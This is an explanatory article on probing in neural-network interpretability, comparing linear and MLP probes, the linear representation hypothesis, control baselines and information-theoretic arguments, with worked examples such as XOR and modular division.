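# Linear and nonlinear probes: what each assumes about how a neural network represents information

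## What a probe is and what its success could mean

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. For example, a probe might predict whether a given word is a noun using only the numbers that a translation network computes while processing the sentence. If the probe does this well on inputs it wasn't trained on, researchers might conclude that the network "represents" parts of speech.

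How much we should trust that conclusion depends partly on the kind of probe. Some researchers accept only linear probes, which compute weighted sums. Others allow probes that are themselves small neural networks. They choose different probes because they disagree about how networks store information.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network processes an input in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the input. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token at each layer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of 8 layers, with 512 numbers to a vector, on move sequences from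 the board game Othello. A game of twenty moves yields 160 activation vectors, one for each move at each layer, and a probe usually takes one of these vectors at a time as input.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the vector at each position is a running total. The network first converts the token into a vector, the embedding. Every later layer computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream:

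residual stream after layer *l* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *l*

Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, and adds its output back through another linear map. (This ignores a rescaling step at the start of each layer.) Rotating the whole space, and the matrices to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Researchers therefore have no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a property, and they use probes on the residual stream to look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

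### Training a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing in terms of two models and two datasets. The original model has already been trained on the first dataset for its own task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The researcher runs this model on a second dataset, labeled with the property of interest, such as each word's part of speech, and records the activation vectors at some layer. The second model, the probe, learns to map these vectors to the labels. Only the probe's weights change during this training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take measurements at many points in a network without disturbing it.

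A probe needs to be tested on inputs outside its training set. An activation vector has enough entries for a probe to fit chance patterns in its training data, so a score on that data would be close to worthless. Li and colleagues, for example, trained on 80% of their pairs of vectors and labels and reported errors on the other 20%.

A linear probe has the form

softmax(*Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the activation vector. The matrix *W* has one row of weights for each possible answer. Multiplying a row by *x* gives a weighted sum, adding the constant from *b* gives that answer's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the answer with the largest weighted sum wins. Alain and Bengio point out a practical advantage: fitting such a probe is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution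 that is merely better than its neighbours. When a linear probe does badly with plenty of data, bad luck in training is rarely the reason.

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, with one hidden layer:

softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

Here *W*₂ computes a number of weighted sums, called hidden units. ReLU replaces every negative one with zero, and *W*₁ takes weighted sums of the results. The formula leaves out constants, as many papers do. Without ReLU, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. The researcher chooses the size of the hidden layer, which determines how much the probe can do. For vectors of 512 numbers and three possible answers, a linear probe without constants has 1,536 weights. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, the default width in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), would have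 515,000.

To see what the extra machinery adds, suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. The four possible vectors are then the corners of a square.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | At least one is 1 | Exactly one is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no |

A straight line separates yes from no in the third column. The line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = ½ separates the corner (0, 0) from the other three, so a linear probe can add the two numbers and compare the total with ½. The last column is the exclusive-or, or XOR, of the two numbers. Its yes corners are diagonally opposite each other, and no line can separate them from the no corners. If a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* were positive on exactly the yes corners, then *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* would both be positive, and so would their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ +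 2*b*. But the scores at the no corners, *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*, would both be zero or less, and they add up to the same expression. A line can get at most three corners right, which is 75% accuracy if all four are equally common.

An MLP probe can compute the XOR with two hidden units. ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) equals 1 when the numbers differ and 0 when they agree, so the probe only has to compare the sum with ½. The network may have arranged its activations this way because later layers need the XOR. Or it may keep *x*₁ and *x*₂ for two unrelated purposes and never combine them, in which case the probe's hidden units did the combining. The probe is 100% accurate in both cases, so accuracy can't distinguish them. If the network had computed the XOR itself and stored it as a third number, a linear probe would have found it.

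### What "represents" can mean

"The network represents P" can mean that the activations contain information about P, so that some method, however complex, could predict P from them. It can also mean, more strongly, that the information is in a form the network's next component can extract directly. Or it can mean that the network uses the information, so that changing the information would change the output. Papers do not always distinguish these meanings. Belinkov found researchers writing about the "quality", "readability" and "usability" of information, often without defining the terms.

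Information can easily be present in an activation vector. Hewitt and Liang observe that if the vector preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives an example, using linear and MLP probes on PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a series of measurements into short patches. Three of the target properties, including volatility, can be calculated from the raw numbers with a formula. MLP probes with 128 hidden units reached 91 to 99% accuracy on these at the embedding, before any attention or MLP layer, and later layers changed this by at most 1.4 percentage points. According to the paper, these probes recover the raw patch and compute the formula themselves. Linear probes on the same vectors improved only after the network's own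 MLP block. The MLP probes alone would have shown that volatility was recoverable at every point tested, but not where the network made it easy to recover.

Researchers usually take a successful MLP probe as evidence that a representation contains the information, and a successful linear probe as evidence that the information is encoded linearly. Linking linearity to what the network's next component can pick up requires a separate argument, which Alain and Bengio began by pointing out that most networks end in a linear classifier.

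Success with either kind of probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between available information and causal use well established, and Belinkov reports a demonstration of it by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. A network can contain information it doesn't use, however simple the probe that finds it. The simplicity of linear probes, which limits what they can add, is therefore not enough to show that they reveal the features a network uses, as some authors have supposed. For this reason, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate the "formation"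 of a representation from its "use". They hold that a claim of use requires an intervention, which means changing the activations while the network runs and checking whether its output changes as predicted.

If a linear probe fails, training found no weighted sum of the activations that predicts P, but the information may still be there in another form. A failed MLP probe is stronger evidence that the information is absent, though a wider probe or one trained on more data might still succeed.

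### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often prefer linear probes because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input that the network itself computes and uses as a unit. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the name "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

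Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, noticed that the usual wording covers two quite different claims. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions. In the strong form all of them do, or the vast majority. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the strong form as an approximate sum,

*h*(*x*) ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

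in which *h*(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x*, each *φ* is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *α* is the strength of that feature in this input. To measure a feature one projects the vector onto its direction, which is a weighted sum and so exactly the kind of thing a linear probe computes. Their definition also has a causal half: adding more of a direction to the activations should shift the network's behaviour accordingly. A probe does not test that half. Even on the measuring half the match is loose, since *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) concludes that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation.

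The choice of probe depends heavily on whether the strong or the weak form is true. If the strong form were true, a property that only an MLP probe could find would almost certainly not be one of the network's features, and the probe's success would come from its own computation. The exception is a network that uses so many overlapping directions that they interfere with one another and the linear probe fails. The weak form doesn't support this inference, because it allows for features that aren't represented as directions.

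Support for the strong form has weakened. Barez and colleagues list a number of counterexamples and judge the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong. The weak form has ample support, but Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" features. They propose replacing it with claims about one feature at a time, each tied to a particular model, layer and dataset. Under their definition, the feature is linearly represented if some *W* and *b* exist for which the average error of *Wx* + *b* on that dataset stays below a stated tolerance. Such a claim can turn out to be false, but it covers only whether the representation has formed, and a separate test is needed to show whether the network uses it.

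### Why researchers also probe untrained networks

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Always guessing the most common answer is usually too low a baseline, because even a network with random weights preserves much information about its input. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to a small image classifier before training it. On handwritten digit recognition, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers because of random features alone.

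For this reason, many studies also train the same probe on an untrained network of the same shape and treat the difference between the two scores as the contribution of training. In the Othello study, the task was to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" was wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes on an untrained network were wrong on only 26.7 to 28.9% of squares, depending on the layer. Li and colleagues attribute this to information about the moves surviving the random weights. MLP probes on the same untrained network did only slightly better, with error rates of 25.4 to 26.4%.

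The small gap between those two ranges indicates that an MLP probe of that size could not compute the board from whatever a random network preserves, so training must account for at least part of the much better score on the trained network. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the network having computed the board, because training might also arrange the raw moves in a way that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

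Hewitt and Liang measured the probe's own capacity more directly. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label, and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, a language model. A linear probe and an MLP probe were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech (97.2% and 97.3%), but on the random labels the linear probe reached 71.2% and the MLP probe 92.8%. Memorising labels is different from computing an XOR, but the result shows how much an MLP probe can contribute by itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme example of this problem. A language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder is formally a probe on that encoder, but it would be odd to credit the encoder with the ability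 to write captions.

Researchers disagree on a remedy. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest possible probe, so that success reflects the representation, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, favour shallow probes but treat linear ones as only the simplest members of a family of polynomials.

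Researchers can therefore interpret the same result in opposite ways. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between linear and MLP probes as a sign of nonlinear representation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) relies on linear probes because a nonlinear one might solve the task on its own, although in its preliminary tests nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions. In Li and colleagues' work on Othello, MLP probes recovered the board but linear probes did poorly. When only the nonlinear probe works, the network may have represented the property, or the probe may have computed it.

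## The argument from how later layers read their input

The main argument for linear probes is based on how later layers read an activation vector. Only those layers can use what the vector contains. If they can extract information only by taking weighted sums, then a property that no weighted sum reveals is of no use to the network at that point, and a linear probe should miss it. An MLP probe that finds the property does so through a computation that the network could not perform.

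### The last layer of a classifier

Alain and Bengio made the argument about image classifiers. Such a network ends with a linear map from the last activation vector to one score per class, followed by a softmax. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct class, and the class with the highest score gets the most probability. Training therefore directly favours activation vectors at the last layer that make the classes linearly separable. The final map has the same form as a linear probe, so a linear probe trained on that vector for the same classes should do about as well as the network.

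Earlier layers are not under this direct pressure, and Alain and Bengio describe any separability there as a by-product, but they still found a great deal of it. They tested ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Linear probes on the network's input misclassified 99% of the test photographs. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at every block but one, where it rose by one percentage point.

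Information theory alone would not lead anyone to expect this. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot add information about the input. The data processing inequality states this formally. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already hold it. Alain and Bengio print a picture of a lion next to a page of hexadecimal code for the same picture. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone who needed to run. What improves from layer to layer is the form of the information, and a linear probe measures that improvement.

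The argument from the last layer, however, covers only the vector that layer reads and the labels that the loss scores. In a language model, the last layer is the unembedding, which computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, so the guarantee applies only to next-token predictions. Researchers usually probe for something else, such as grammar or the truth of a statement. Earlier layers are free to represent such information nonlinearly, which Davies and Khakzar list among the reasons for using nonlinear probes.

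Experiments on language models also do not fit the argument well. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing proofs of linear structure apply only to the vector just before the unembedding, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one study they review, which covered hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and several other behaviours, linear probes worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Researchers have found nonlinear codes most often in the last layer. If the output step were the main cause of linear structure, we would expect the reverse, and Lee and colleagues list the discrepancy as an open problem. It may arise because the middle layers also begin by taking weighted sums, which would favour linear structure at every depth.

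### Explicit information in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already made a similar argument about brains. In a simplified model, a neuron adds up its inputs, each weighted by the strength of a synapse, and fires if the total passes a threshold. A single neuron can therefore apply a linear classifier to the signals it receives from other neurons. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) used this to explain what the visual system has to do. About a million cells carry signals out of the eye, so one glimpse of a face is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. As the face turns or moves, the point travels over a curved surface. The surfaces for two different faces don't cross, so the signals contain the information about who is present. But they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary separates them.

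On this view, the visual cortex gradually untangles the surfaces until a linear classifier can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox cite recordings from monkeys in which linear classifiers could identify an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area, despite changes in the object's position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. So the visual cortex does seem to untangle the surfaces, and to do so before the inferotemporal cortex responds.

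Some neuroscientists went further and made linear readout the definition of an "explicit" representation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, object that this definition puts too much trust in linear classifiers. Researchers already distrusted nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain could not exploit, but Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. They pick up any weighted sum that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not any neuron computes it. In one scanning study, classifiers reached 86% accuracy with activity from V1 and only 65% with activity from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ specialises in visual motion. A classifier can also fail when the information is present. Another group could not decode face identity from scans of a region of the monkey brain where single-neuron recordings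 show that identity is strongly represented.

Some of these difficulties come from brain scanners, which average over many neurons. Interpretability researchers can record every activation exactly and look up the weights that each later component applies to it. The objection about greed still holds for them, because a linear probe learns its own weights instead of using those of the later components.

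### What each part of a transformer reads

In a transformer, researchers can check how later components use the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes its input from there, and "writes" to it when it adds its output back. Let *x* be the stream's vector at one position after the normalisation step that comes before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the unembedding.

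An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information between positions. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes each head as reading through three matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much one position attends to another, and the value matrix determines what information the head moves. An MLP layer consists of hidden units, or neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes each neuron as reading along one direction of the stream and writing along another. The unembedding reads the stream after the last layer.

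| Matrix | First step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Query | *W*_Q *x* at the attending position | dot product with the key of each position |
| Key | *W*_K *x* at each position attended to | softmax turns the dot products into attention weights |
| Value | *W*_V *x* at each position attended to | average using the attention weights, then a linear map back into the stream |
| MLP input | *w*·*x* + *b* for each neuron | a nonlinear function of that number, then a linear map back into the stream |
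| Unembedding | *w*·*x* for each token in the vocabulary | softmax gives the probability of each next token |

Each of these matrices first takes weighted sums, as a linear probe does. An ordinary MLP neuron's output depends on the vector *x* only through a single number, *w*·*x* + *b*. If the stream contains two yes/no properties as two numbers, each 0 or 1, then neither *w*·*x* + *b* nor a linear probe can separate the cases where their XOR is true from those where it is false, unless an earlier layer has stored the XOR as a third number.

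Storing the XOR separately also helps because an attention head averages what it reads through its value matrix. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions where the pair of numbers is (0, 1) and (1, 0). The XOR is true at both, and the average is (½, ½). If the pairs were (0, 0) and (1, 1), the XOR would be false at both, but the average would still be (½, ½). No probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell these cases apart after averaging. If the XOR were stored as its own number, its average would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. This advantage applies only when heads spread their attention, since a head that attends to a single position can pass on either kind of code intact.

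These matrices can also extract less than a linear probe can, because the network's training has already fixed their weights. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested six language models on twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, using function vectors, which steer a model towards a task when added to its activations. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked although the model's own unembedding could not extract the answer from the intermediate activations. MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units could extract it in 5 of those 10. The paper infers that the information was in a nonlinear code. But the experiment compares a fixed linear map with a trained nonlinear one, and a newly trained linear probe might have succeeded too. The result is better evidence that activations can hold information in directions that the unembedding does not read.

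### Further reasons to expect directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) presented the version of the argument that most interpretability researchers now know. They argue that if the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, a neuron in the next layer can select one feature and respond to it consistently. With a nonlinear code, they write, the model could not do this in a single step.

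They also offer a reason based on how features get into the activations. The simplest thing a neuron can do is match its input against a template, its weights, and respond more strongly the closer the match. An MLP neuron writes its response into the residual stream as a multiple of one fixed vector. If the neuron detects French text, more evidence of French produces more of the same vector, so the neuron represents French as a direction by default. But a layer has many neurons, and a property may correspond to a pattern across several of them instead of to any one.

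Their remaining reason for expecting directions is statistical efficiency. If French text always adds the same vector, then whatever a later layer learns to do with that vector on French news reports also applies to French recipes. If every combination of language and subject had its own arbitrary position, the network might have to learn how to handle each one separately. This argument doesn't depend on how the next neuron processes its input. It is strongest for properties that combine freely with many others, and weaker for a property that matters in only one kind of context.

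Elhage and colleagues add that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, measured by the number of arithmetic operations. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because ReLU takes very little arithmetic regardless of how much it adds to what a network can compute.

They accept that a network can build a nonlinear code and retrieve information from it over several layers, and they give an example, but their intuition is that this is generally inefficient. They also observe that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. In the XOR example, the vector is linear in the two stored properties. A linear probe for the XOR fails because the XOR is not one of the features, and that failure is evidence against the linear representation hypothesis only if there is independent reason to think that the network uses the XOR.

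The argument about the next neuron is less closely connected to the definition of a linear representation than it looks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, in which the vector is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a weighted sum of the vector's entries recovers each feature's strength to within a small error. The weights that read a feature need not point along that feature's direction. Suppose a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the activations and a happy text adds (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) give 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one, so they measure "cat" perfectly, although the two directions are only 45 degrees apart. To read one feature accurately, the weights must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others.

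A sum of directions can also fail to be linearly accessible when too many features are active at once for the available dimensions. The argument from later layers supports only linear accessibility. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and an activation function to each linear probe, which turns it into an ordinary neuron, does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. A linear probe is therefore a good substitute for a single neuron that reads the layer.

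Yet a successful linear probe may overstate what the next neuron can do. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) makes this point by contrasting linearly separable features with a stricter kind, for which a weighted sum plus a constant gives the feature's value with only a small error on every input. Suppose a neuron should respond only when two properties are both present. If two weighted sums *s*₁ and *s*₂ are each close to 1 for yes and close to 0 for no, then ReLU(*s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1) is close to 1 when both properties are present and close to 0 otherwise. Linear separability might only guarantee that each sum is positive for yes and negative for no. On some input *s*₁ might be 5 and *s*₂ might be −1, and the neuron would then output 3 although the second property is absent. Linear probes for the two properties could still both be 100% accurate, because a probe's prediction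 depends only on which score is highest, not on the size of the sums.

### From one weight matrix to a whole layer

So far the reader has been a single weight matrix or a single neuron. But a network doesn't have to use its neurons one at a time. An MLP layer as a whole computes

*W*_out *g*(*W*_in *x*)

where *g* is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the formula again leaves out constants. This is an MLP probe without the final softmax. The two hidden units that let a probe compute an XOR could just as well be two neurons in the next layer. In many transformers an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, which makes 2,048 for a stream of 512, or about twice the hidden units of the default MLP probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. If such a probe can extract a property, then in principle the next MLP layer can too. Some researchers conclude that a probe should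 have the shape of the component that reads the vector.

Attention also does more than take weighted sums. A head's score for position *i* attending to position *j* is the dot product of two linear readings. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) combines the query and key matrices into a single matrix *W*_QK, which gives

score = *x*ᵢ *W*_QK *x*ⱼᵀ / √*d*

with *d* the length of the query vector. Multiplied out, this is a weighted sum of products, each taking one number from position *i* and one from position *j*. When a position attends to itself, the two vectors are the same, and the score can contain the product of two numbers in a single vector. If the network writes yes as 1 and no as −1, the product of two properties is −1 exactly when their XOR is true. A head could therefore pay less attention to its own position whenever the XOR is true, although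 no linear probe on that vector would find the XOR.

Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP, in which even a single unit multiplies two readings:

*g*(*w*₁·*x*) × (*w*₂·*x*)

The function *g* in Llama models turns 1 into about 0.73 and −1 into about −0.27. Suppose *w*₁ reads one property and *w*₂ the other, each written as 1 or −1. The product *g*(*w*₁·*x*)(*w*₂·*x*) is positive when the properties agree and negative when they differ, so a single unit computes their XOR. The claim that a neuron receives only *w*·*x* + *b* is therefore false for these models.

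This account has so far taken the normalisation step for granted. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input this is close to a linear map plus a constant. But the standard deviation varies between inputs, so the step is nonlinear across inputs. DiCarlo and Cox mention that a similar operation in the brain can "bend" a representational space.

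Layer normalisation is mostly harmless for a feature that already has a direction. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that it turns one fixed direction into another and divides the feature's strength by the standard deviation of the whole vector. The exception is a direction whose entries are all equal, because subtracting the average removes it. If a neuron responds only above some threshold, the feature strength needed to activate it therefore rises and falls with the standard deviation.

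In special cases, normalisation can also make a nonlinear code linear. Suppose a stream contains only the two numbers (*s*₁ + *s*₂, 1), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are properties that are each 1 or −1. When the properties agree, the vector is (2, 1) or (−2, 1). When they differ, it is (0, 1), which lies halfway between those two points, so no linear probe can separate it from them. Dividing each vector by its length changes the second number to 0.45 when the properties agree and leaves it at 1 when they differ, so a linear probe can then read the XOR from it. In a stream with hundreds of numbers the effect would usually be faint, because everything else in the vector also contributes to its length. Still, the example shows that a linear probe on the raw residual stream is a different test from one on the normalised vector, which is what the later components read.

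The premise therefore holds for a single weight matrix but not for a whole layer. The remaining argument is about efficiency. An ordinary MLP layer needs at least two neurons to extract an XOR, but only one to extract a feature with its own direction. If ten later layers use the XOR, each has to extract it again unless one of them writes the result into the stream. Properties with many uses should therefore tend to end up in a linear form, but there is much less reason to expect this of a property that only the next layer uses.

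This also suggests testing linear probes on later layers when only a nonlinear probe succeeds. If the next layer extracts the property and writes it to its output, a linear probe should succeed there. A property that is not linearly decodable at any layer is less likely to be one the network uses. The check is not decisive, because an MLP layer may compute a further result directly from the nonlinear code without writing out the property itself.

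### A theorem about linear interfaces

Saurez, Lee and Har make the stronger claim that the transformer architecture makes linear structure necessary. They focus on two places where information passes through a linear map, the value path of an attention head and the unembedding, which they call linear interfaces. Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem states that any "communicable" feature the model decodes through such an interface must occupy the same subspace in every context. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should both produce activations with a component in the same subspace.

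To prove the theorem, let *h*(*c*) be the activation vector in context *c*. If a linear interface delivers the feature, then the relevant output is *w*·*h*(*c*) for some fixed weight vector *w*. When two contexts give the same output, their activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*, since any other difference would change the output. We can therefore split *h*(*c*) into a part that carries the feature and a part perpendicular to *w*, which does not affect the output. The feature-carrying parts span the subspace in the theorem.

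Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in at least two different contexts and a linear map recovers its value through the interface. Their theorem that such a feature has a fixed linear location is correct but close to a restatement, because the definition already assumes that the feature is linearly decodable. The proof also describes the split of *h*(*c*) as unique, which holds only if the feature-carrying part is required to point along *w*, and in that case the subspace is the line through *w*. The theorem doesn't show that the features a network uses must be communicable in this sense, which is the point in dispute when only a nonlinear probe succeeds. Saurez and colleagues say that features working through query-key attention may fall outside the result.

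Their tests on language models show that many features have usable directions. With Llama 3 8B, they took the activations for the names of animal classes, such as "mammal", and used them as directions for classifying descriptions of animals that did not mention the class. With six classes, the best single attention head was right 84% of the time. For six emotions, the best head was right 52% of the time. Choosing the best head inflates these numbers somewhat, but they are well above chance, and the method needs no labelled examples. The results support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't show whether the same models also use features without directions.

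The most informative part of the paper for the choice of probe is a small experiment in which Saurez and colleagues replaced a network's usual linear unembedding with an MLP output head. They trained this network, a two-layer transformer, to divide numbers modulo 97. Dividing 5 by 2, for example, gives 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 97. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting the probe influence the network. On held-out problems, the MLP head reached about 95% accuracy and the linear probe about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

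They repeated the training from different random starting weights, or seeds. In some runs the network found what they call a Fourier solution, which places the numbers around circles so that arithmetic becomes rotation. In exactly those runs the linear probe succeeded as well. It is easy to see why a circle suits a linear probe. Suppose that the network stores its answer as an angle *θ*, in the form of the two numbers cos *θ* and sin *θ*. For a candidate answer with the angle *φ*, the probe can use cos *φ* and sin *φ* as its weights, and the score is

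cos *φ* cos *θ* + sin *φ* sin *θ* = cos(*θ* − *φ*)

which is largest when the two angles are equal. The correct answer gets the highest weighted sum.

Saurez and colleagues interpret the experiment as support for their theorem, since the linear structure became optional once they removed the linear output. With an ordinary linear output there would have been little to test, because a network that solves the task through a linear map necessarily makes its answers linearly decodable. The runs without a Fourier solution are more interesting. A linear probe mostly missed the answer in the activations, but a nonlinear part of the network used it to produce the output, so it is clear that the network, rather than an added probe, did the nonlinear computing.

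An MLP layer in the middle of an ordinary transformer reads the residual stream much as the MLP head read those activations. But the head was the only component that read the final activations, whereas the residual stream also feeds later attention heads and, at the end, a linear unembedding. These other components may well lead the network to represent many features as directions, but the experiment does not measure how strong this effect is.

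## The case for richer probes from information theory and symmetry

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain, a probe too simple to extract all of it will underestimate the amount. The argument from later layers instead limits a probe to what the network itself could use.

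### Why the most accurate probe measures information best

Let *T* be the label that a probe should predict, such as a word's part of speech, and let *R* be the activation vector. The entropy *H*(*T*) measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vector, and *H*(*T* | *R*) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

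The English text in the study has sixteen parts of speech, with an entropy of 3.61 bits. The entropy would be 4 bits if all sixteen were equally common, but some are much more common than others.

Nobody can calculate *H*(*T* | *R*) exactly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every vector. A probe supplies an approximation *q* to those probabilities. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log *q* for the correct label, is the loss that training minimises. The cross-entropy can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty:

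*H*_q(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T* | *R*) + average KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. So *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*) is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data gives the tightest bound. The best probe on BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on the English text, so the vectors contain at least about 3.38 bits of information on parts of speech. If a linear probe had reached 0.40 bits, its bound of 3.21 would also have been correct, but less informative.

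To estimate the information, a probe has to learn how the vectors relate to the labels, and the better it learns this, the better the estimate. On this account, it makes no sense to worry that the probe itself might have "learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call it a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) uses the same criterion to search for the individual neurons that carry a property, but notes that the criterion favours a high estimate of the information, while the search is meant to show how the network organises that information. The same mismatch arises in the choice between linear and nonlinear probes, where both sides usually agree that the information is present but disagree about what its form shows.

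### Why an unrestricted probe reveals nothing about the network

Pimentel and colleagues then prove a result that undermines their own definition. Let *S* be the sentence. BERT computes its activations from *S* alone, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does:

*I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

Now assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then some function, however complicated, recovers the sentence from the activations. Since that function is also a processing step, the inequality applies again in the other direction:

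*I*(*T*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*))

The two quantities must be equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence.

The assumption is mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. The proof does not account for the limited precision of numbers stored in computers, but a vector of several hundred such numbers still has far more possible values than there are sentences of ordinary length.

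The proof doesn't depend on training. A plain list of the words contains as much information as BERT, and so does a network with random weights if it also gives different sentences different representations. A perfect probe would therefore give all of them the same score. That score would measure how well an English sentence determines its parts of speech, rather than anything about a network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and recommend that future work study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't define ease.

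Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters even for someone who only wants to measure information. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Under the same assumption, a BERT vector determines which word it stands for, so it must contain at least as much information as the fastText vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. BERT had the higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the total entropy. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, a result that perfect probes could not produce.

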